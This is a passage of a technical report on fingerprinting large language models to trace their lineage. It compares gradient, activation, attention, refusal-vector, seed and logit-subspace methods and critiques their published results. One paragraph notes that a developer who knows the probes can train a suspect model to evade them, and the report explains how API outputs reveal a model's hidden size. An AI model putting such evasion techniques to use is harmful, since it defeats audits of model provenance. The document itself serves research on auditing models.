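The weights affect only *u*, which always has length 1, so the norm of the gradient equals the length of the input unless the output is exactly zero. A random vector with more entries is longer, so the norm reflects the width of the layer. If the entries of *x* have a variance of 1, the gradient for a layer with 4,096 inputs will have a norm of about 64, whether the layer's weights came from Meta, Mistral or random initialization.

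The standard deviation is almost as uninformative. *G* has *d* × *m* entries, where *d* is the number of inputs to the layer and *m* the number of outputs. Their squares add up to ‖*x*‖², which is about *d*, so the average square is about 1/*m*. If the mean is close to zero, the standard deviation is about 1/√*m*.

The fingerprint that Wu and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 1B fits these formulas. The model's embedding matrix holds 2,048 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. From these two dimensions alone, the formulas give a norm of about √2,048 ≈ 45.3 and a standard deviation of about 1/√128,256 ≈ 0.0028. The paper reports 47.8 and 0.0029.

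The same paper measures gradient norms for individual layers of this model. Under five kinds of noise, the down-projection matrices in the feed-forward blocks scored 1.76 to 1.77, while the other matrices all scored about 0.88. Wu and colleagues suggest that down-projections amplify gradients because they act as information bottlenecks. The number of inputs is a simpler explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, a down-projection has 8,192 inputs and the other matrices have 2,048. By the formula, four times as many inputs should give √4 = 2 times the norm, which matches the measured ratio. A separate random-noise baseline gave more varied scores, which Wu and colleagues cite as a reason to prefer random noise. By the same formula, this variation can come only from differences in the length of the inputs.

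Ten of the 16 features (four norms, four standard deviations and two counts) depend almost entirely on the model's size and shape. Adversarial noise is a slight exception because TensorGuard calculates it from the model's own gradients, so the input depends a little on the weights. The weights do affect the other six features, which are four means, the skewness and the kurtosis. A derivative that receives the same noise as its parent might therefore keep similar values for these six. But even these features may differ little between models. If the inputs and outputs both roughly follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is 6 for any weights, and the printed value for Llama 3.2 1B is 6.46.

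Architecture alone could therefore account for most, perhaps all, of the 94%. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, and the eight base models all differ in size or shape. The two most similar, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, have layers of the same width, but Llama's vocabulary is four times as large. An auditor could match most of the derivatives to their base models from the dimensions in their configuration files, without computing a gradient. A fair test would need models that share an architecture but were trained independently, such as Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B, and Wu and colleagues included no such pair. This explanation is an inference from their equations, and nobody has tested it directly. A researcher could test it by filling each architecture with random weights and checking whether TensorGuard still assigns it to the same family.

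The three misplaced derivatives fit this explanation fairly well. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to extensive fine-tuning, but at least two of the three models also had an altered architecture. One was Phi-lthy4, a role-playing model made from Microsoft's Phi-4. In *Phi-lthy4*, its developer, sicarius, describes removing eight layers, which reduced the model from 14 billion parameters to 11.9 billion. The model's page now cites the misclassification as proof of originality. Another was gemma-3-4b-novision, a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B with the image-processing parts removed. In *Gemma-3-12b Text-Only*, gghfez describes the same conversion for a larger Gemma model. The third was AuthorMist, a derivative of Qwen2.5 3B that TensorGuard placed with Llama 3.2 1B. Both base models have a hidden width of 2,048, but so do the other Qwen2.5 3B derivatives, which TensorGuard placed correctly.

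Wu and colleagues report that a 2B Gemma model and a 3B Llama model had remarkably similar fingerprints, although different companies had trained them on different data. They acknowledge that gradients alone may not be enough to distinguish models with similar architectures. This is a serious weakness in a theft case, since competing labs often use similar architectures.

### Independent tests of TensorGuard

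*SoK* includes a benchmark called LeaFBench, which compares 13 source models with 149 suspects, making 1,937 pairs. *SoK* tests an adapted version of TensorGuard on it. This version drops the parameter count, which is much larger than the other features, and compares fingerprints by correlation because differences in scale can make the original distance measure useless. It had an AUC of 0.798 and found 37.4% of derivatives at a false positive rate of 1%. Two tests that used only the weights, including the standard-deviation statistic from the Pangu dispute, had AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995.

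The results also varied widely by source model. The AUC was 1.000 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.933 for Qwen2.5 7B, and only 0.411, worse than guessing, for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. The two Qwen models have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the gap between them. The adapted fingerprint evidently responds to something besides size and shape, but in this case that made it less reliable as a guide to lineage. LeaFBench can't show how much TensorGuard depends on architecture, because the benchmark's seven base models also differ in size or shape.

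The adapted version ran much faster, taking about 110 seconds for four models on two consumer graphics cards. The other white-box methods took 44 to 50 seconds. Using gradients therefore doesn't have to take an hour per model.

Huang and colleagues tested TensorGuard on models that process both images and text. Its AUC was 0.846, and it found 48.8% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. The AUC was highest (0.989) for models with lightweight fine-tuning, which changes or adds only a few weights, and lowest (0.686) for merged models. Wu and colleagues had expected TensorGuard to tolerate quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, but had not tested this. On quantised models, the AUC was 0.767 in Huang and colleagues' tests and 0.749 on LeaFBench.

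Huang and colleagues also compared five pairs of models. The models in each pair came from different families but had the same or similar language components. TensorGuard gave every pair a similarity of at least 0.988. Some of these scores may reflect real ancestry. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B were developed separately as complete models, but both contain the language model Qwen3-8B, so a high score is correct for that component. The score of 0.989 for Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B is harder to explain by copying, because their language components differ in size.

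On 64 distilled students, TensorGuard had an AUC of 0.494, about the same as guessing, as expected when students don't inherit their teachers' weights.

### Why input gradients might be more informative

Shao and colleagues proposed ZeroPrint after asking how much outputs and input gradients each reveal about a model's weights. They analyse a single unit, *Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*), where *X* is the input, *W* a weight, *K* a constant and *f* a non-linear function. Its input gradient is

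*D* = *W f*′(*WX* + *K*)

The weight appears in the output *Y* only inside *f*, which can compress differences between weights, whereas in *D* it also appears outside as a multiplier.

To compare the two, Shao and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of different observations shift when a parameter changes slightly. If a small change in *W* makes some observations much more likely, an investigator can estimate *W* precisely from relatively little data. Formally, the Fisher information is

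*I*(*W*) = E[(∂ log *p* / ∂*W*)²]

where *p* is the probability density of the observation and E denotes an average over possible observations. The theorem says that

*I*(*W*) from *D* ≥ (4 + *c*₁² / (2*W*²*c*₂²σ²)) × *I*(*W*) from *Y*

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the first and second derivatives of *f* at *K*, and σ² is the variance of the input. The gradient thus provides at least four times as much information about the weight as the output does. For SiLU, a non-linear function common in language models, the factor is 4.5 when *K* = 0 and *W* = σ = 1.

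The factor of 4 arises because the gradient's spread is approximately proportional to *W*², while the spread of *WX* + *K* is proportional to *W*. *WX* + *K* therefore provides Fisher information of 2/*W*² about the weight. Applying *f* cannot add information, so *Y* provides at most 2/*W*². The gradient is approximately *c*₁*W* + *c*₂*W*²*X*, so raising *W* by 1% widens its spread by about 2% instead of 1%. Fisher information depends on the square of this sensitivity, so doubling the sensitivity multiplies the information by four. The average value of *D* also depends on *W*, which accounts for the other term.

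The theorem assumes that *X* follows a normal distribution centred on zero and that a straight line approximates *f*′ well enough near *K*. It covers one unit and does not automatically extend to a network with billions of weights. It also assumes that the input is random and that the observer sees *Y* or *D* but not the *X* that produced it, whereas a real auditor chooses the prompt. In the one-unit model, an auditor who knew *X* and *K* could often work out *W* exactly from a single output, in which case the gradient would add no information.

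A quantity that reveals more about a weight is not always a better fingerprint. High Fisher information means the observation changes noticeably when the weight changes. That sensitivity helps distinguish unrelated models, but because fine-tuning changes weights, it can also make a derived model look less like its parent.

### Estimating a Jacobian from replies

When a model's inputs are numerical, an investigator can estimate its gradients without access to its internals by changing each input slightly and recording how the output changes. This is called zeroth-order estimation. It doesn't work directly on text, so ZeroPrint replaces words instead.

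Shao and colleagues take the first 20 words of two programming exercises and ask the model to complete the code. They make four variants of each prompt by replacing three words with similar ones. The replacements preserve the meaning only loosely. In one published example, "Write a function" becomes "Book a function" and "True" becomes "Fact". ZeroPrint sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, or 200 queries in total. A separate sentence-embedding model turns each prompt and reply into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. ZeroPrint averages the lists for each prompt's 20 replies, which reduces the effect of random sampling.

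It then subtracts the original prompt's numbers from each variant's to get an input change, Δ*x*, and does the same with the averaged replies to get an output change, Δ*y*. The aim is to find a matrix *J* for which Δ*y* ≈ *J*Δ*x*. *J* has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but each original prompt has only four variants, so a vast number of matrices would fit the data perfectly. ZeroPrint chooses among them by ridge regression, which minimises

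Σ‖Δ*y* − *J*Δ*x*‖² + α‖*J*‖²

The first term penalises poor predictions, and the second penalises large entries in *J*. With one number instead of 768, an input change of 0.2 and an output change of 0.1 would give an estimated sensitivity of 0.5. If α is 0.01, ridge regression reduces this to (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2² + 0.01) = 0.4. The penalty also sets *J* to zero in every direction that none of the variants covered. ZeroPrint averages the matrices from the two original prompts and correlates the result with the reference model's matrix.

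Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint on LeaFBench, where the standard 200 queries gave an AUC of 0.720. Using 14 variants of each original prompt raised the AUC to 0.778 but took 600 queries. Sending each prompt only once lowered the AUC to 0.607, while going beyond 20 repeats brought little improvement. Using more than two original prompts also made little difference. Code completion prompts worked best, while prompts from Wikipedia gave 0.698 and those from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, gave 0.622. Shao and colleagues think that code leaves a model fewer ways to continue, which makes its replies more consistent.

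Shao and colleagues also simulated a service that rephrased incoming prompts or added noise to the model's logits. The altered model's fingerprint still had a similarity of 0.865 to 0.913 with the original's. They do not give the similarity of unrelated models under the same conditions, so it is unclear how well the test would distinguish an altered model from an unrelated one.

### Why this is not gradient access

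A true input gradient describes how a model's numerical outputs respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent its input tokens. ZeroPrint instead swaps whole words and measures how the meaning of sampled replies shifts. A separate sentence-embedding model quantifies both changes, so the matrix ZeroPrint produces depends on that model as well as on the suspect. When Shao and colleagues tried five embedding models, the AUC ranged from 0.683 to 0.721. ZeroPrint also explores at most eight of 768 directions in its standard setting, whereas someone with the weights can compute exact gradients in every direction.

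The Fisher-information theorem does not explain ZeroPrint's results. Its proof relies on the rule that processing an observation cannot add information about the weights. The same rule applies to ZeroPrint, which calculates its matrix using only the prompts, the replies and a fixed embedding model, so the matrix cannot contain more information about the suspect's weights than the replies do. If ZeroPrint outperforms other text-based tests, it must make better use of the text. For example, subtracting one averaged reply from another may remove content that any competent model would have produced. ZeroPrint is a black-box test that an ordinary API customer can run.

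Access to probabilities would remove much of the sampling noise. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a grey-box test of how a text's probability changes when someone replaces words or phrases. Before release, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen texts as a planted fingerprint. Models tend to give memorised texts a higher probability than slightly altered versions, so each memorised text sits near a local peak in probability. Computing the peak's curvature exactly would require second derivatives, which is impractical for a large model, so *EverTracer* estimates it from the differences in probability. The replacements must be small enough to preserve the meaning but large enough to produce a measurable drop.

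Even when the suspect is closed, exact input gradients can guide a search on the reference model for unusual prompts. TRAP, one of several such tests in *SoK*, uses them to choose which tokens to change until the reference model gives a predetermined answer, such as a particular number. The suspect's replies are still the only evidence about it. The search is slow, and in the four-model comparison TRAP took almost 11,000 seconds, while the adapted TensorGuard took about 110.

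## Attention patterns and internal activations

An investigator who has a model's weights can run it on a text and record what each layer computes, without calculating any gradients. Investigators usually run the reference model and the suspect on the same texts, called probes, and compare the recordings. Fine-tuning can change a model's weights substantially while the model still processes most texts much as its parent did, so these recordings may reveal a relationship that comparing the weights directly misses.

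Each layer divides its attention among several heads, and every head sets its own weights. For the three-token input "Lines never meet", one head might produce this attention matrix:

| | Lines | never | meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| never | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| meet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each row contains one position's attention weights, which add up to 1. The zeros appear because a position cannot attend to later tokens. Any model that splits the text into these three tokens produces three-by-three matrices, whether its hidden states contain 2,048 numbers or 8,192. The number of matrices may still differ between models, because it depends on how many heads and layers each has. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 matrices for every text.

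The investigator can also record the hidden state after each layer. Most tests keep only the last token's hidden state, because only that one can depend on the whole text. Hidden states are harder to compare than attention matrices, partly because their size can differ even between related models. A hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B but 2,048 in Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, which was pruned from it. Even when two models have hidden states of the same size, the hundredth number in one need not correspond to the hundredth in the other.

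### Hidden states and centred kernel alignment

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing the relationships between texts. They run each model on 200 statements from TruthfulQA and record the hidden state at layer 18. They then build a 200 × 200 table for each model, in which an entry is large if the two texts produced similar hidden states. If the matrix *X* holds one model's hidden states, with a row for each text, its table is *K* = *XX*ᵀ. The other model's hidden states, *Y*, give *L* = *YY*ᵀ. The two tables are the same size even if the models have different widths.

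Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which AWM applies to weights, measures how well the tables agree:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*m* − 1)²

Here *m* is the number of texts, *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. In effect, the formula centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

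Suppose one model represents three texts by the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a wider model represents them by (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Both place the second text halfway between the other two, so their CKA is 1. A third model represents the texts by 1, 2 and 1, which makes the first and last identical, and its CKA with the first model is 0. As with weights, reordering or rotating the coordinates of the hidden state doesn't change the score.

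In the original experiments, derivatives of Llama 2 7B kept high scores. The heavily retrained Llemma scored 0.996, pruned models scored at least 0.928, and a merged model scored 0.937 to 0.964 against its three parents. Unrelated models, including Qwen 1.5, Baichuan 2 and Mistral, averaged 0.22 at layer 18. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with OpenLLaMA and Amber, which have the same type of architecture but were trained on different data. Both scored low, so architecture alone does not produce a match. These comparisons do not establish whether shared training data could produce one.

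### AttnDiff

In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply CKA to changes in attention. They write 60 pairs of prompts, ten each on code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety. The two prompts in each pair differ by one word that reverses the meaning, such as "never" and "always" in a sentence about whether parallel lines intersect.

AttnDiff runs a model on both prompts and subtracts one set of attention matrices from the other. If the word "always" changed the last two rows of the example matrix to (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the differences would be (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (0.2, −0.3, 0.1). When the prompts in a pair have different numbers of tokens, AttnDiff first averages neighbouring entries to make the matrices the same size.

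AttnDiff then keeps the three largest singular values of each difference matrix. In the example, these are about 0.398, 0.044 and 0. They describe how much attention moved and in how many independent patterns, but not which words gained or lost it. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each pair of prompts yields 3,072 numbers. AttnDiff calculates the CKA of the two models' numbers across all 60 pairs. A high score means edits with similar effects in one model also have similar effects in the other.

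The subtraction matters most for heavily retrained derivatives. With ordinary attention matrices, Llemma scored 0.29 and CodeLlama 0.51 against their parent, while unrelated models averaged 0.37. After subtraction, the two derivatives scored almost 0.99 and unrelated models averaged 0.16. Testing a 7B model takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

| Change to the parent model | AttnDiff similarity |
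|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B | 0.986–0.999 |
| Training on human preferences | 0.999–1.000 |
| Merging of weights | 0.956–1.000 |
| Pruning | 0.982–1.000 |
| Quantisation | 0.945–1.000 |

Derivatives of Gemma 2 2B scored somewhat lower, from 0.911 to 0.932. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report scores of at least 0.987 under distillation, but these compare each student with the base model it started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. Its high score against Qwen shows that AttnDiff can still match the student to its base model after this training, but does not show whether AttnDiff could identify R1 as the teacher.

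One result does seem to show a trace of a teacher, but it rests on three scores that are incompatible if they come from the same probes. FuseLLM-7B is a version of Llama 2 7B trained to match probabilities from several models, including MPT-7B. It scored 0.996 against Llama 2 7B and 0.785 against MPT, while Llama 2 7B and MPT scored 0.219 against each other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred tables. The angle is about 5° between FuseLLM and Llama 2, and 77° between Llama 2 and MPT. The angle between FuseLLM and MPT must therefore be at least 72°, which limits their similarity to about 0.30.

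AttnDiff also separates derivatives from unrelated models less cleanly than you would expect from the averages. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested 36 derivatives of Llama 2 7B and 33 unrelated models, AttnDiff's AUC was 0.988 and REEF's was 0.987. At a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff caught every derivative, but its precision of 81.8% implies that it also flagged eight unrelated models. At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models, but the reported F1 implies that it missed eight derivatives. These errors are hard to reconcile with the paper's individual scores, which are below 0.23 for the listed unrelated models and above 0.95 for nearly all Llama 2 derivatives.

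The unrelated models with individual scores included Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Yi-6B and several versions of Qwen2.5. Yi-6B scored only 0.036 despite its Llama-style architecture, so a similar architecture alone does not produce a high score. None of the controls was trained on the same data as Llama 2.

### Why unrelated models can score highly

Both methods did much worse in a later comparison. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 14 reference models from seven families with every other model in a pool of 56, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models. This gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues propose a test called TrFP instead.

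| Test | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 71.4% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 0% |

Part of the problem is that CKA is biased upward when the hidden states have many more dimensions than there are probes. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random data, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and got a CKA of 0.976. Long random rows are nearly at right angles to one another, so in each set every row resembles only itself, and CKA scores the two sets as almost identical. For random data with *d* columns and *m* rows, the score is about *d*/(*d* + *m*), which gives 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. A corrected formula that leaves out the comparison of each row with itself lowered the score to 0.001.

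The correction makes much less difference for real hidden states, lowering REEF's average for unrelated models from 0.718 to 0.646 in a smaller test. To find out whether architecture explained the rest, Tang and colleagues compared seven unrelated models before and after replacing all their weights with random ones. The corrected CKA averaged 0.69 for the trained models and 0.46 for the random ones, so architecture and the probes account for a good part of the similarity, and training adds more. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data for similar tasks develop similar internal representations. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by varying the training data.

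Hidden-state similarity can point to the wrong parent. Even with the corrected formula, Qwen3-1.7B-Base resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) slightly more than its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Alibaba made both base models, so they may well share training data. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of 22 suspects when the candidates included other members of the same family.

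AttnDiff's result is less damning. With averages of 0.988 and 0.751, a higher threshold could still separate many pairs, and Tang and colleagues took their threshold of 0.5 from earlier work on other tests. But an investigator who based a threshold on the original scores for unrelated models would have set it far too low.

It is not clear why the results differ so much. Tang and colleagues reproduced AttnDiff's scores for Llama 2 derivatives to within about 0.003, which suggests that the choice of unrelated models matters more than the implementation. The original AttnDiff tests compared all the unrelated models with Llama 2 7B, whereas most of the models in the later tests are newer and may share more training data. For REEF, the implementation probably matters too, because an instruction-tuned version of Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B scored 0.971 against Llama 2 7B in the original REEF paper and 0.424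 in the later one.

### Computational trajectories

TrFP follows the hidden state from layer to layer. Two models may represent a text similarly at layer 18 but arrive there by different steps. For each probe and each layer, TrFP records three numbers:

- the length of the change made by the layer, divided by the length of the hidden state before it
- the difference between that ratio and the previous layer's
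- the distance of the hidden state from its starting point.

Suppose a hidden state starts at (3, 4), the first layer moves it to (6, 8), and the second moves it to (6, 3). Each change has a length of 5. The hidden state has a length of 5 before the first change and 10 before the second, so the ratios of the change's length to the hidden state's prior length are 1 and 0.5. The difference between these ratios is −0.5. The distance from the start is 5 after the first layer and about 3.2 after the second, because the second change partly undoes the first. The ratios, their difference and the distances from the start depend only on lengths, so reordering the hidden state's coordinates does not affect them.

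TrFP subtracts the average over all 200 probes at each layer, which removes what the probes have in common. It then puts the three numbers on comparable scales and measures the cosine similarity between the two models' numbers for each probe and layer. If one model has more layers, TrFP pairs layers at the same relative depth. The final score is the average of these similarities.

TrFP gave fine-tuned derivatives of Llama 2 7B scores above 0.999 and pruned ones scores of at least 0.884. Quantised models scored 0.83 to 0.92, and a merged model scored about 0.80 against each of its parents. At a threshold of 0.5, TrFP classified every pair in the main comparison correctly. Two weight-based tests also produced no false positives in that comparison, but they missed 6% and 8% of the related pairs.

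The 672 unrelated pairs provide less evidence than they seem to, because they come from only seven families, three of which are versions of Qwen. TrFP did separate Llama 3.1 8B from Mistral 7B, which has layers of the same width, and this comparison partly controls for architecture. Tang and colleagues argue that trajectories are distinctive because each layer's change depends on the model's own parameters. Hidden states also depend on those parameters, so the support for TrFP comes from the experiment rather than this argument. A stricter control would compare two models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

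A developer who knows the probes can train a suspect model to evade them. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, this pushed TrFP's similarity on the known probes towards −1. AttnDiff's score fell less in four runs by its own team, dropping from 0.992 to 0.738 in one and staying above 0.91 in the others. On probes not used in the training, TrFP's similarity stayed above 0.5 and AttnDiff scored at least 0.935, which gives investigators a reason to keep their probes private.

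### Models that handle images

A model that handles images usually combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder converts the image into tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. Developers often build different image models around the same language model, so a test designed for text may detect the shared language model but not the differences between the other components.

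AttnPrint, by Huang and colleagues, uses attention from text tokens to image tokens. Attention between text tokens largely reflects the original language model, whereas text-to-image attention also depends on how the developer trained the vision and language components to work together. Image-to-text attention is less useful because image tokens usually come first and cannot attend to the text that follows.

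For each text token, AttnPrint lists the attention to every image token in order. A Fourier transform separates the slow variations along this list (low frequencies) from the fast ones (high frequencies), and AttnPrint keeps roughly the lowest fifth of the frequencies. Huang and colleagues expect the low frequencies to reflect broad attention patterns from the original training, and expect fine-tuning, quantisation and merging to disturb mainly the high ones. The lowest-frequency component is the average of the list, so the fingerprint partly records how much attention the image receives overall.

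AttnPrint adds up the squares of the remaining values and averages the sums over all heads and text tokens, which leaves one number per layer. It then pairs the two models' layers so that their numbers are as close as possible, and calculates the correlation. The pairing can inflate the score. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 have a correlation of −0.5, but pairing equal values raises it to 1.

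On the image models, AttnPrint had an AUC of 0.994 and found 96.4% of derivatives at a false positive rate of 1%. It found all the quantised, merged and lightly fine-tuned models, 95.2% of the fully fine-tuned ones and 94.1% of the pruned ones. White-box tests built for text models did worse. HuRef, which compares invariants of the weights, found 86.3% of derivatives; the standard-deviation statistic from the Pangu dispute found 78.6%; and REEF found 68.4%.

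Huang and colleagues conclude that tests for text models do not transfer reliably to image models. This conclusion is fair at a low false positive rate, although HuRef's AUC was still 0.978. The tests differ more on the five pairs with the same or similar language components. TensorGuard scored all five as nearly identical and HuRef gave four of them at least 0.969, while AttnPrint scored all five between 0.219 and 0.653. A high score is correct for an investigator looking for a shared language model, but AttnPrint's lower scores are more useful for determining whether one complete image model came from the other.

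These pairs show that two models can share a language model without having a high AttnPrint score, but not whether this would still be true if their developers also used the same image encoder and image-text data.

### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, build a fingerprint from the effects of alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They average a layer's hidden states over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. This difference, called a refusal vector, gives the direction separating the two groups. They average these directions over most layers and compare models by the cosine similarity of the results.

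The method matched all 76 derivatives to the correct model family out of six. Quantised models scored at least 0.966 and merged ones 0.67 to 0.79. Eight independently trained models, including Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, scored within about 0.03 of zero against one another. Each model arranges its hidden state along its own arbitrary axes, so even models that refuse in the same way would normally give vectors with a cosine near zero. Shared data or architecture is therefore unlikely to produce a match. But unlike CKA and TrFP, the method depends on the order of the positions in the hidden state.

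Two models whose makers had removed the alignment training scored 0.47 and 0.50, well above the unrelated models but far below ordinary derivatives. Both were made from Llama 3 8B, while the listed reference models include only Llama 3.1, so the version change may explain part of the drop. Pruning lowered scores more. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against five other descendants of the same model.

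### Traces of the random seed

A model's random initial weights bias it toward certain tokens before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, ran untrained models on 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the most likely next token for each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would predict any given token about 0.002% of the time. An untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token after 6.35% of the longest sequences. With another random seed, it predicted a different token after 10.2% of them.

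Li and colleagues trace this to the non-linear function in the feed-forward blocks, which treats positive and negative inputs differently, so its average output is not zero. The next matrix turns that average into a shift in the same direction for every input. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens, which cancels many of their differences and leaves the common direction. The random weights determine that direction and therefore the favoured tokens.

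The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where the preferred token came up only 0.06% to 0.09% of the time. The preferred token also changed with sequence length, even when the seed stayed the same. A single preferred token would therefore make a poor fingerprint for such a model.

*SeedPrints* uses the broader pattern of initial biases and reports that it remains statistically detectable through large-scale pretraining and later adaptation, in both Llama-style and Qwen-style models. The paper also reports that other fingerprints are unreliable early in pretraining because they rely on traits that appear only after substantial training. Li and colleagues say the method can distinguish models trained in exactly the same way from different seeds. Of these tests, this one controls most directly for shared data and architecture, since the models share both and still do not match.

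Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that two models can generate distinguishable text even if they differ only in random seed. This supports the idea that identical training data does not produce identical models, though telling two models apart is easier than recognising their descendants.

Like the weight tests by Zhu and colleagues, SeedPrints detects whether two models started from the same random weights. As a result, neither method can show which of two related models is the parent, and both should classify a distilled student with its own starting weights as unrelated to its teacher.

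## Full logit vectors and token rankings

An investigator who cannot get a suspect model's weights may still be able to get its complete output for one token, meaning a logit or logprob for every entry in the vocabulary, or at least the ranking of the entries. A model's last layers restrict which complete outputs it can produce, whatever the prompt, and the restriction differs from model to model. Researchers have built three signatures from this restriction. One treats the possible outputs as a flat subspace, another treats them as the surface of an ellipse, and the third uses only the token ranking.

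### The linear signature

The logits ℓ = *Wh* are a weighted sum of the columns of *W*, with the entries of the hidden state *h* as the weights. Since *W* has only *d* columns, where *d* is the hidden size, a model's logits always fall in the same *d*-dimensional subspace of the *v*-dimensional space of possible logit vectors, where *v* is the vocabulary size. For Olmo 3 8B, *d* is 4,096 and *v* is 100,352, so an output from another source would have to satisfy more than 96,000 separate linear equations to land in the subspace by chance. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proposed using this subspace to identify a model.

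Suppose a model has a single hidden number and three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", with *W* = (2, 1, 0). If *h* = 1, the logits are (2, 1, 0), and if *h* = 3, they are (6, 3, 0). After centring, every output is a multiple of (1, 0, −1). Suppose an API returns the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their logarithms are −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303, which centre to (0.828, 0.135, −0.963). The closest multiple of (1, 0, −1) is (0.896, 0, −0.896). The residual, the difference between the two, has length of about 0.166, so this model did not produce the output.

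In practice the residual is never exactly zero, because computers round numbers. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 come from this model with *h* = 1, but rounding them to three decimal places leaves a residual of about 0.001. An investigator has to allow for errors of that size.

The investigator can get the subspace directly from *W* or, without the weights, from any *d* linearly independent outputs of the model, since every other output is a linear combination of them. The check requires full outputs but not the prompt, so it works even when the system prompt is secret. In 2024, researchers could still reconstruct full outputs from some commercial APIs for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

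An investigator can also find a model's hidden size by collecting outputs until every new one is a linear combination of those already collected. Finlayson and colleagues gathered nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and found that they spanned about 4,600 to 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would add spurious dimensions. Hidden size is weak evidence of ancestry, since Llama 2 7B and Olmo 3 8B both have one of 4,096. But if the hidden size changes from one week to the next, the provider has replaced the model.

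Finlayson and colleagues tested how specific the subspace is using Pythia, a family of open models with many published intermediate checkpoints. They took an output from Pythia 70M at training step 120,000 and calculated its residual against the subspaces of other checkpoints and other Pythia models. The output fitted only the checkpoint that produced it, not the ones immediately before and after. Training keeps adjusting *W*, and each adjustment tilts the subspace. In the toy model, changing *W* from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1.01, 0) leaves a residual of about 0.008 when *h* = 1, several times the rounding error.

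Disguises that leave a model's outputs unchanged, such as reordering its hidden units, do not affect the subspace. The signature also depends only on the last layer, so a model with a copied unembedding matrix would have the same signature as the original even if the rest of it were trained from scratch.

### Reading an update from outside

A customer who records a provider's outputs over time can use this dependence on the last layer to work out what kind of change the provider has made. Finlayson and colleagues suggest these interpretations:

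| Logits for a fixed prompt | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | A LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an efficient way to fine-tune a model. It freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the change has a low rank, often 16 or 32. Finlayson and colleagues left finding an efficient way to detect such a change to later work. The third row also applies only if the developer uses LoRA on the last layer. Developers often use it only on the attention layers, which would put the update in the second row. The fourth row cannot distinguish full fine-tuning from a model swap, because a completely different model would also change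 the whole subspace.

### Fine-tuned suspects

*A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) adapts the linear signature to detect derived models. The owner queries the suspect model and measures how far each output lies from the subspace spanned by the columns of the owner's *W*. If the suspect returns probabilities instead of logits, the owner adds a column of ones to *W* to absorb the unknown constant by which log-probabilities differ from logits. Xu and colleagues list the method as black-box, but in this report's terms it is grey-box because it cannot work from text alone.

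A suspect whose last layer has changed will fail this check, so Yang and Wu added a second one that counts how many dimensions the suspect's outputs add to the owner's subspace. If LoRA adds *AB* to the unembedding matrix, the new logits are

(*W* + *AB*)*h* = *Wh* + *A*(*Bh*)

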